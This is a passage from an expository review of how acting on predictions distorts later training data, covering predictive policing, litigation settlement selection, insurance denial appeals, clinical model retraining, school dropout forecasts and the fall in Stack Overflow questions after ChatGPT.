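| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime.

Of the 157 extra arrests in the boxes, 100 were of Black people, whose share of arrests rose from 49% to 56%. After accounting for differences between divisions, the change in ethnic mix was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). But with so few arrests, the test could easily have missed a shift of several percentage points.

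Isaac disputes the finding and notes that Brantingham and Mohler turned their research into the PredPol company in January 2012, while the trial was under way. He recalculated the arrests per 100,000 residents and reported a significant difference between ethnic groups. But dividing by population can't change the comparison between the two kinds of day, because each division had the same residents on both. In Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, an increase of 122% whether measured as counts or rates. He appears to have applied a test meant for counts to these rates, which makes its p-value unreliable. His objection that the study counted arrests for every kind of offence is stronger, since property crimes made up only about 11% of Foothill's arrests in one police dataset.

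Even a perfect comparison of arrests on the two kinds of day would not have tested for long-run drift. The analysts probably relied on mostly the same crime records as the algorithm, so both sets of maps could have had the same bias. The two methods also alternated within each division. Any incidents that officers discovered on an algorithm day went into records that the analysts could use the next day, so feedback would have affected both methods. No division took part for more than eight months. A test of drift would need to assign whole divisions to one method for years and measure crime separately from police records, for instance by surveying victims.

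The trial's forecasts also used crimes mostly reported by the public, for which the urn model predicts little runaway feedback. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to such data, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts use arrests or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. Their result is therefore compatible with the simulations of drug crime.

Records from actual use cover more places but don't isolate the effect of feedback either. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for dozens of American police agencies and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. Without a separate measure of crime, these differences could come from real crime rates, unequal reporting, old patrol patterns or feedback.

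Oakland's police turned down PredPol, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, so the deployment that Isaac and Lum simulated never took place there. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Other forecasting tools have remained in use. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore adopted predictive policing around 2018 without first studying its likely long-run effects.

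## Court and appeal records: how the observed cases differ from the rest

A police department can survey residents about crimes that officers never recorded, but a researcher can't ask anyone how a settled lawsuit would have ended, because no judge decided it. Most tests of dispute selection therefore look only at cases that reached judgment, though a few researchers have found ways to examine settled cases too.

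### Claim files, old juries and fee records

Klerman and Lee think the best test may be David Studdert and Michelle Mello's study of medical malpractice. Studdert and Mello asked experts to read the files of settled and tried claims and judge whether each involved a medical error. Of the claims with an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one.

Suppose half of 1,000 claims involve an error. About 50 of the error claims and 115 of the others would go to trial, so errors would make up 30% of the trials. A developer could restore the original mix by counting each tried error claim ten times and each tried claim without an error a little over four times. But the developer would need the experts' reading of the settled files to work out those weights.

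In the Priest-Klein model, very strong and very weak claims both settle. In this study, strong claims settled more often than weak ones. Klerman and Lee suggest that doctors may have more at stake than patients, or may know more about what happened. Either explanation would leave too few strong claims in the court record. The study doesn't show whether close claims went to trial most often, because its "no error" category includes both hopeless claims and close ones.

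Klerman found another way to observe both settled and tried cases in thirteenth-century England, where victims could prosecute crimes privately. For a time, the two sides could settle. Judges then began to ignore the settlements and ask juries for a verdict. Juries therefore decided disputes that the parties had probably expected to keep out of court.

Klerman and Lee report that defendants were guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. But later in the same review they describe the prosecutors' win rate at trial in this study as low, which fits 37% much better than 82%, so the two figures may have been swapped. The gap is strong evidence of selection either way, but anyone who wants to correct for the selection needs to know its direction. If the figures were swapped, the stronger cases settled, as they did in the malpractice study.

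A third source, the confidential closing statements filed by New York City lawyers who work for a share of the winnings, led to a different conclusion. These statements include settlement amounts as well as trial awards. Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee multiplied the awards by the overall chance of winning at trial and compared the results with the settlements. The averages and distributions were almost identical, so high-value disputes were no more likely to settle than low-value ones.

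But disputes with the same value can differ in strength. An 80% chance of winning $50,000 and a 40% chance of winning $100,000 are both worth $40,000. If strong claims for small sums tended to settle and weak claims for large sums tended to go to trial, the comparison could miss that difference in strength. Leandra Lederman did find a difference in value in the US Tax Court, where cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial.

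### Win rates where more cases settle

Without information on settled cases, researchers can compare types of lawsuit that settle at different rates. Joel Waldfogel did this with American data in 1995. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials in the categories where only about 10% of cases were tried, but their win rate varied widely where trials were common. Klerman and Lee regard this as evidence for the fifty-percent limit, since a low trial rate suggests that both sides predict outcomes accurately. Many other studies test only whether plaintiffs win half of all trials, and nearly all find that they don't. That isn't a fair test of the prediction, which applies only when both sides have equal stakes and make very small errors.

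*Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) repeated Waldfogel's comparison with 476,709 cases from Taiwan. Only 24% of them settled, even if every case the plaintiff withdrew is counted as a settlement. Plaintiffs won at least part of their claim in about 86% of the judgments. Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by region, procedure, level of court and subject, and found that win rates were closer to 50% in groups where more cases settled. When they left out debt collection, groups with a settlement rate ten percentage points higher had win rates about one point closer to 50%. They found no such relationship among cases worth more than $75,000.

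Default judgments could explain part of this pattern. When a defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff wins and the case doesn't count as settled. A category with many defaults therefore has a low settlement rate and a win rate far above 50%, even if nobody has selected close cases for trial. About 70% of Taiwanese debt cases end in default, compared with 17% of other cases. Including the debt cases roughly doubles the strength of the relationship between settlement and win rates, which is consistent with this explanation.

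The Taiwanese data also suggest that some cases are filtered out before anyone discusses settlement. Win rates moved towards 50% as the amount at stake rose, although cases with higher stakes settled less often. Chang and Hubbard credit Klerman with a possible explanation. If suing costs $1,000, a $2,000 claim is worth filing only if the chance of winning is above 50%, but a $20,000 claim is worth filing at anything above 5%. Court records would then lack weak claims for small sums. The explanation should apply to appeals too, but win rates on appeal didn't follow the same pattern.

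### A forecast at every filing

Lera and colleagues measured how predictable each case was, whereas win rates describe groups of cases. They studied 102,721 civil cases that began between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts across 12 US states. They used a language model to extract facts from 835,190 filings and orders, such as the area of law and whether a judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss. For each filing, they also found the earlier cases with the most similar records and calculated how often plaintiffs had won them. They trained the forecasting model on the oldest 80% of cases and tested it on the newest 20%. Each forecast used only what was on file at the time.

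The model chose the right outcome out of three for 61% of documents, while always predicting a settlement would have been right for 45%. A simpler model that didn't use the text, similar cases, or the past results of judges and law firms was right for 58%. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful information. Injury and other tort cases were the easiest to predict, and disputes over business, intellectual property and real estate were the hardest.

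The extra information mostly helped with cases that were already fairly clear. Lera and colleagues divided the documents into fifteen equal groups, ordered from the most certain forecasts to the least. In the most certain group, the full and simple models disagreed on only 3% of documents, and the full model was right about 90% of those. In the least certain group, they disagreed on 45%, and the full model had no advantage.

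The cases that lasted longest were already hard to predict at the first filing. Lera and colleagues compare the early exit of clear cases to the selection of disputes for trial, except that the exits happen throughout litigation. They can't tell whether the remaining cases are hard to predict because the law is unsettled or because the important evidence isn't in the court file.

### Why settlements peak in the middle

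About a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled. That share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the least predictable documents. The fall as uncertainty increased fits the Priest-Klein model, but the low settlement rate among the most predictable documents doesn't, because two sides that both know who will win should settle.

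Lera and colleagues suggest that defaults and dismissals end many clear cases before the parties have anything to bargain over. The Taiwanese debt cases support this explanation. Most of these cases ended in default, and in about 95% of the debt cases the plaintiff won everything.

But part of the pattern results from their use of entropy to measure uncertainty, as they acknowledge. A forecast with the highest possible entropy gives settlement a one-in-three chance. If such forecasts are accurate on average, a third of those cases must settle, which is about what the data show. The part of the pattern that agrees with the theory would therefore appear even if the theory were wrong.

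Settlements are rare among the most predictable cases partly because the most confident forecasts were usually of a win or a loss. Two invented forecasts show how entropy can mislead.

| | Win | Loss | Settlement | Entropy | Chance of a win if the case is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 | 89% |
| Case B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.64 | 50% |

Cases A and B are equally clear when measured by entropy, but they are near opposites in the Priest-Klein model, because the plaintiff in case A has a strong claim and case B is a toss-up. Lera and colleagues got the same overall pattern with a second measure, one minus the largest of the three probabilities, but the two cases also score the same on that measure. They propose a better test that would measure only the uncertainty between a win and a loss.

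Even that test would need better labels, because many plaintiffs settle privately and then ask the court to dismiss the case, and Lera and colleagues count those dismissals as losses for the plaintiff. They record 34% settlements, 44% losses and 22% wins. An earlier study of two federal districts put the settlement rate at about two thirds. If that rate applied here, 33 of every 44 recorded losses would be settlements. The true number is probably lower, because state courts handle many routine claims that end in default. Still, some of the model's confident and apparently correct forecasts of a loss may have been for cases that settled. Clear cases may therefore settle more often than recorded, which would bring the results closer to the simple theory.

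### Supreme Court forecasts

A 50% win rate can come from close cases or from an equal number of certain wins and certain losses. To distinguish between these, Stiglitz trained a language model on the US Supreme Court terms that began from 2010 to 2023. He then used it to estimate the probability that the justices would reverse the lower court's decision in each of the next term's 56 cases.

The average probability was about 0.65, and very few cases looked like certain losses for either side. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein. He argues that the average is above 0.5 because the justices choose which cases they hear and tend to pick decisions they want to overturn.

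The test depends on calibration: events forecast at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Stiglitz measured this partly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The model scored about 0.16. The Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases, so a forecast of a 73% chance of reversal in every case would have scored about 0.20.

That comparison also shows a weakness in the test, which is that mid-range forecasts can mean either that the cases were close or that the model lacked information. A forecaster who knew only the Court's usual reversal rate would give every case about a 70% chance of reversal. Those forecasts would be well calibrated, but none would identify a certain loser, even if the parties knew who was going to win. Stiglitz's model had some useful information, since it was right in 46 cases, five more than someone who always predicted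 reversal. It was also right every time it was at least 75% confident. This may mean its confidence was too low, in which case the Court heard more one-sided cases than its probabilities imply.

The model also used transcripts of oral argument, which takes place long after the parties could first have settled. Without the transcripts, its accuracy fell from 82% to 71%. It predicted 40 cases correctly, one fewer than always predicting reversal would have. The forecasts are therefore a poor measure of what the parties believed when they decided to keep litigating.

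Criminal procedure cases had the lowest average chance of reversal, at 0.54. Stiglitz suggests that defendants facing prison will pursue appeals with worse odds, as the theory predicts when one side has more at stake. But there were only ten such cases, and he warns that even the full term has too few cases to settle the question. He proposes extending the method to the federal appeals courts and comparing the forecasts for cases that reached the Supreme Court with those for cases that stopped earlier.

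### When a court makes itself easier to predict

These studies compare cases without changing how well anyone could predict them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, made its cases easier to predict by naming the judges early. If people settle when they can predict better, this should have led to more settlements. Jordan (2007, *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*) found signs that it did, but concluded that "the effect is far from dramatic".

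In a 1998 letter quoted by the law blog The Race to the Bottom, Chief Judge Harry Edwards wrote that the policy's main purpose was the convenience of the parties. He thought litigants were wrong to believe that the choice of judges predicted the result, but was happy for them to settle because of it. The court hadn't designed the policy as an experiment, and the judges didn't know whether more litigants had settled.

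A small effect from naming the judges early is consistent with the Priest-Klein inequality, because two sides that are equally unsure who the judges will be can already agree on the odds. Early naming makes settlement more likely only if it reduces a disagreement about those odds, for example when each side had been counting on a friendly panel. Settling an appeal also saves less than settling earlier, because the two sides have already paid for the earlier stages of the case.

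The names of three judges are also much less informative than a forecast based on thousands of similar cases. A better test would follow a court's cases before and after lawyers there start using prediction software, alongside a similar court where lawyers don't use it. None of these studies makes that comparison. A randomised trial in Mexico City gave forecasts directly to litigants, but it didn't follow a court through successive versions of a model.

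The record would have to show which cases settled and who won the rest, because private, shared and one-sided forecasts should affect these outcomes differently. It would also have to identify private settlements. If software led 10 more of every 100 cases to settle privately and end in a dismissal, and researchers counted those dismissals as losses, plaintiffs would seem to be losing more often even though they had been paid. If a developer retrained on the same labels, the next model would learn to forecast losses in cases that plaintiffs had settled for money.

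### Health insurance denials and appeals

Health insurers' records have a similar gap, because an insurer usually reconsiders a denial only if someone appeals. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the American public insurance programme for older people. Its insurers denied about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

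Of every 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal, and 96 of those appeals (82%) succeeded. This doesn't show that 82% of all denials were wrong, because nobody reconsidered the other 883. Even if every successful appeal exposed an error and every failed one confirmed a correct denial, the overall error rate would still depend on how many of those 883 denials were wrong.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong |
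|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 82% | 82% |
| All | 98% |

People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 82%. But very ill patients may be unable to appeal however strong their case is. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because a doctor may have sent records missing from the original request.

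The same problem affects a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the algorithm to override doctors and stop paying for nursing care too soon. They claimed an error rate above 90%, based on how often appeals succeeded, but also said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, the success rate is almost no evidence about the denials that patients didn't appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed.

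An insurer that retrained a denial model on appeals would learn about some of its wrongful denials but not about the unnecessary care it approved, because patients don't appeal approvals. A bank has the opposite problem, since it sees which of its loans go bad but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the insurer also recorded every unappealed denial as correct, the new model would learn to repeat any mistakes among those 883 cases.

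Acting on a prediction of how long a patient will stay can also change the length of the stay. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home as a result, the recorded stay matches the forecast, whether or not the patient was ready to leave. The error rate would be better estimated if independent doctors reviewed a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. Studdert and Mello did much the same when they had experts read the files of claims that never reached a jury.

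## Hospital and school records: when acting on a risk score changes the outcome

Hospitals usually still record what happens to the patients their models flag, but treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors who see a high score may prevent the drop by giving fluids and hydrocortisone immediately.

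Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of an emergency, and 40 of them would have one if nobody treated them. The hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and the treatment halves the risk, so 20 patients have an emergency. A model retrained on that year's records gives the next 100 such patients a 20% risk. That is below the cutoff, so the hospital doesn't treat them.

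| Year | Forecast risk | Treatment | Emergencies per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |

The forecast is 20 points too high one year and 20 points too low the next. On average, 30 patients a year have the emergency, compared with 20 if the hospital had kept treating them.

Keeping older records solved the problem in the example of the 100 disputes, but it doesn't solve this one. If the hospital trains on all its past years, starting with a year before it had the model, the forecast after the first year stays between 30% and 33%, and patients still get the treatment only every other year. This happens because the data mix treated and untreated patients without distinguishing them.

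With a cutoff of 15%, the hospital would keep treating these patients after retraining, and the new forecast of 20% would be correct as their risk with treatment. A doctor who mistook it for their risk without treatment might decide that the treatment wasn't worth its side effects.

### Models that look worse because they work

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in a 2019 article, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They point out that the more a model and the treatment improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. In the example, 60 of the 100 alerts would have been false alarms without treatment, and 80 look false with it. If the treatment prevented nine in ten emergencies, 96 would look false. When accuracy falls, developers often refit the model to newer data, but Lenert and his co-authors warn that this may not always be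 the best response.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues ran simulations on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to estimate how quickly retraining could damage a real model (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, 2023). In the first scenario, they split the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and simulated its use in the next. They changed some of the deaths it had correctly predicted into survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings and saved the patients. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

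Every model was set to catch 90% of deaths, so any damage appeared as a drop in specificity, the share of survivors that the model correctly leaves unflagged.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model of deaths once | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Building a model of deaths after a kidney-injury model had been in use | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Using both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

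In an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), average specificity over all the rounds fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented 50%. Most of the drop came in the first two or three rounds.

A second assumption may explain why the first 5% did more damage than the next 45%. The simulation also changed 1% of the unflagged survivors into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had called them safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them. Preventing 5% of those deaths removes four or five deaths from the records, while neglect adds about five among patients who looked healthy. To catch 90% of deaths, the next model then has to flag many more healthy-looking people. Vaid and colleagues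 write that retraining did harm even with little or no neglect, but these figures include neglect.

The second scenario shows how one model can distort the data for another. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If doctors used the kidney model to prevent half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths would disappear from the records. A developer who later used these records to build a model that predicts deaths might not know that the hospital had used a kidney model.

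The result for two models used together depends more on how the simulation defined an invalid forecast. Once doctors acted on one model's forecast, the simulation counted the other model's forecast for that patient as invalid, even if the treatment had not made it wrong.

### When harm keeps a forecast accurate

When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors sometimes reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) mentions small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the patient is predicted to die.

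In van Amsterdam and his co-authors' main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so the hospital stops treating them, even though they would have benefited most because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

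To see what happens to the model's measured accuracy, suppose the hospital has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and used to give them all radiotherapy. In this invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with it and 25% without it.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
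|---|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Survival once the hospital uses the model | 60% | 25% | 0.68 |

AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises because using the model has widened the gap between the two groups. Fifteen more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months, but a hospital that monitored only AUC would think the model had improved.

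A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 25% survived. But after retraining, the model predicts 25%, the hospital withholds radiotherapy as before, and 25% survive, so the check no longer shows a problem. Retraining makes the harm permanent here, as it did for the borrowers whose higher interest rate caused the defaults used to justify it.

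van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on old records and stays calibrated once doctors use it, then it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. The retrained model in the example passes both checks because its training data came from a hospital that was already withholding radiotherapy.

Accuracy can also fall because treatment is working. Suppose the hospital has the 100 patients with a 40% risk of an emergency and 100 others with a 10% risk. Treating the first group reduces its risk to 20%, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart and lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew the model because of the lower AUC, it would have 20 more emergencies a year.

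Van Amsterdam and his co-authors give a table for working out whether a change in AUC means benefit or harm. The user needs to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whether the hospital treated everyone or no one before it had the model. The table covers only two kinds of patient, and most hospitals were already treating some patients and not others before they had a model.

### Drift in working hospitals

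Two large recent studies measured how deployed models changed, but neither isolated the effect of doctors acting on the forecasts. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate a patient's risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. The study used 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, 18.3% died or entered hospital in early 2017 and 14.3% in early 2021.

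The rate among patients who were not flagged also fell, from about 2.2% to 1.7%. Risk therefore fell by roughly a fifth in both groups. Successful treatment prompted by the scores should have lowered it mainly among the flagged patients, so a general fall in hospital admissions is a better explanation. Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four became less accurate. The AUC of a sepsis model, for example, fell from 0.80 before deployment to 0.75 after the first six months of use. The forecasts also became too high on average. Effective treatment could cause this, but the decline in calibration was most closely associated with missing, late or unavailable data. In the two systems that logged whether staff acknowledged or overrode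 alerts, these responses had little association with the decline.

One of those systems predicted whether a patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours. Doctors worried by a high score might order the move, which would make the prediction come true. So even within one hospital, doctors' treatment decisions in response to scores could make a model look either worse or better.

Kopanitsa excluded systems that were undergoing retraining, and Kolla and colleagues recalculated every score with the original model, so their studies don't show whether retraining on treated patients compounds the error as it did in the simulation. They are still good evidence that deployed models drift. *From model failure to system harm* cites some evidence in favour of updating, from a long-running study of a kidney-injury model in which accuracy drifted unevenly and updating could improve it.

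### Wisconsin's dropout forecasts

A forecast that changes few outcomes can't distort the records much. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System may be an example. The state's education department ran it from 2012 to 2023, using more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether they would finish high school on time. The department trained new models every year on the five most recent groups of students with known outcomes.

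Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, a chapter of Perdomo's 2023 thesis. They had forecasts and outcomes for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80.

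To test whether the labels affected graduation, the researchers compared students on either side of a cutoff. The system gave each student a range for the probability of graduating. A student whose whole range was below 78.5% got a high-risk label, and one whose range included 78.5% got a moderate-risk label. Students whose range ended just below 78.5% should have been much like those whose range ended just above it, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would show the effect of the label.

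| Change of label | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.6 percentage points | −2.4 to +7.6 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the intervals include effects large enough to be useful. The comparison also covers only students near a cutoff. Schools could see the underlying scores as well as the labels, and a counsellor who relied on the scores would have treated students on either side of the cutoff alike. A second analysis that didn't rely on the cutoff also found no evidence of an effect.

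If the high-risk label does add 4.8 points, students who would have graduated 70% of the time graduate about 75% of the time, and a retrained model overestimates their graduation rate without the label by about five points. The equivalent error in the hospital example was 20 points. Any distortion would also have taken years to appear, because the first available scores are for eighth-graders in 2013–14, whose graduation records couldn't have entered the training data until about 2018.

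The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, but overstating risk in this way isn't proof that a model is succeeding. In a hospital, it might suggest that staff were acting on the warnings and preventing the outcome. There is little sign that this happened with the students.

Perdomo and his co-authors think the system was accurate but ineffective because it mostly identified struggling schools. Adding facts about individual students to a model that already had facts about their schools and districts reduced its squared error by only about 10%. Within a school, picking students by their scores was therefore little better than picking them at random, no matter how good the help was. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the state never told schools how to respond to a score, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools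 did.

### Recording treatment and estimating untreated risk

Without such records, a developer can't tell a student who was never at risk from one a teacher helped. Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model. The hospital in the first example could then see that the 20% risk applied only to treated patients.

This works if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features are otherwise alike. Suppose half of the 100 patients have an untreated risk of 60% and the other half 20%, but doctors can see the difference only at the bedside, and it isn't recorded. They treat the sicker half, whose risk falls to 30%. In the data, 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones have emergencies, so the treatment looks harmful. The model would estimate everyone's untreated risk at 20%, although the true average is 40%.

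In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) replied to Lenert and colleagues that adding the treatment to an ordinary model is not enough. They want developers to estimate the "treatment-naïve risk", the chance of the outcome if nobody intervenes. This requires data on whatever influenced both the doctors' decision to treat and the outcome, including changes in a patient's condition after the forecast.

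It also requires some untreated patients to compare with. If the hospital treats everyone above its cutoff, it has none, just as the bank had no repayment records for the applicants it refused. It would have to use records from before the model or take the treatment's effect from a clinical trial. If it knew that the treatment halves the risk, it could double the 20 emergencies to recover the original 40. If it wrongly believed that the treatment prevented only a third of emergencies, it would estimate an untreated risk of 30% and stop treating these patients, because that is not above its 30% cutoff.

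Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use the same idea to monitor a model's accuracy. They estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add those events back before scoring the model. In their simulations, when the alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share of alerts that proved right was off by about 65%, while the corrected share stayed close to the true value.

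The correction needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can confirm from the records alone that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The correction also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. If a doctor becomes less watchful because a patient has no alert, events among unflagged patients change too, and the correction doesn't account for that change.

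### Withholding some scores

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding the score for a random group of patients. Their outcomes show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on it. Suppose 1,000 patients a year would get an alert, and the hospital withholds it for 100 of them. If doctors wouldn't otherwise treat them, about 40 will have the emergency, give or take five. That is precise enough to show that the retrained forecast of 20% is wrong. But the alerts would have prevented about 20 of those emergencies. Ansari and colleagues warn that the ethical objection to withholding scores grows as doctors come to rely on a model and its use becomes standard care.

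If doctors would have treated some of the 100 patients anyway, the hospital learns the risk under ordinary care rather than with no treatment. Ordinary care is the right comparison for deciding whether the model helps, but the risk measured under it would understate the danger of withdrawing treatment altogether.

Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may also learn to recognise the same warning signs in the rest. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors recommend randomising caregivers instead, so that some have the model for all their patients and others for none. The difference in their patients' outcomes shows whether the model improves care, provided the two groups of caregivers don't share what they learn from it. A school system could do the same with whole schools. The US Department of Education ran such a trial of an early warning system in 73 schools in 2014. After a year of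 limited use, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools that had the system, but the system had no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

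## Language models: questions no longer asked in public and text written by models

Language models learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text, much of which companies take from the public web. A popular chatbot can change what people write there, because people ask it questions they would once have posted on a public site and publish text that it wrote. Some also rate its answers, and the company can use those ratings to train the next version.

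### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a public site where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. Developers of early language models relied on it heavily for training data. The site received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In September 2026 it received 969. These counts come from the site's public database, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The counts exclude deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

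The number of questions on Stack Overflow had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, so the totals can't show how much of the later fall ChatGPT caused. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates this by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, and two were for mathematics, which the first version of ChatGPT handled badly. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% towards the end of that period. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too.

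Those figures count both questions and answers. Questions alone fell by about 10%, an estimate just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, perhaps because good answers earn less recognition on a shrinking site. For a model developer, an answer works much like a label, so the site may have been losing labels faster than cases.

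Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a marked fall in questions, using the same months of the previous year as a comparison. They estimate that daily visits dropped by about a million, or 12%. Programming forums on Reddit, a discussion site, showed no decline on the same topics. Burtch and colleagues think the stronger social ties there gave people a reason to stay.

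Researchers disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, compared with 15% to 22% for people who had posted before. Burtch and colleagues found that newer accounts were the most likely to drop out. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped users by number of earlier posts, while Burtch and colleagues grouped them by account age, which may explain part of the disagreement.

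### Whether the remaining questions are harder

Early evidence on whether questions had become harder was limited. Votes on posts hardly changed, and although Burtch and colleagues found that complexity rose, they measured it by counting words of six or more letters. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python programming, after checking its grades against questions on which four people agreed. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from about 15% to 53.8%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics that people had already asked about many times, where a chatbot has the most material to learn from.

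The share of advanced questions can rise even if people don't ask more of them. Applying the Python percentages to the whole site's monthly counts gives a rough idea of how many they asked.

| Difficulty | Questions in November 2022 | Questions in December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37,000 | 280 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 58,000 | 1,500 | 97% |
| Advanced | 16,000 | 2,200 | 86% |

The number of advanced questions also fell, but more slowly. Some of the decline would have happened without ChatGPT, because the site was already shrinking. Han and colleagues estimate that by November 2025 the total number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend, which would put advanced questions about 28% below theirs.

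According to Knowledge at Wharton, Sharma and Li found that questions combining topics in a way nobody had before rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,672 a month. Their data end in 2023. By September 2026, the whole site was receiving fewer than 1,672 questions a month.

### How far the comparison with settlement holds

Lawsuits with a clear outcome settle because the two sides agree on who would win, and easy programming questions aren't posted publicly because a chatbot answers them. In both cases, a developer who trained a model only on recent public records would have few easy examples.

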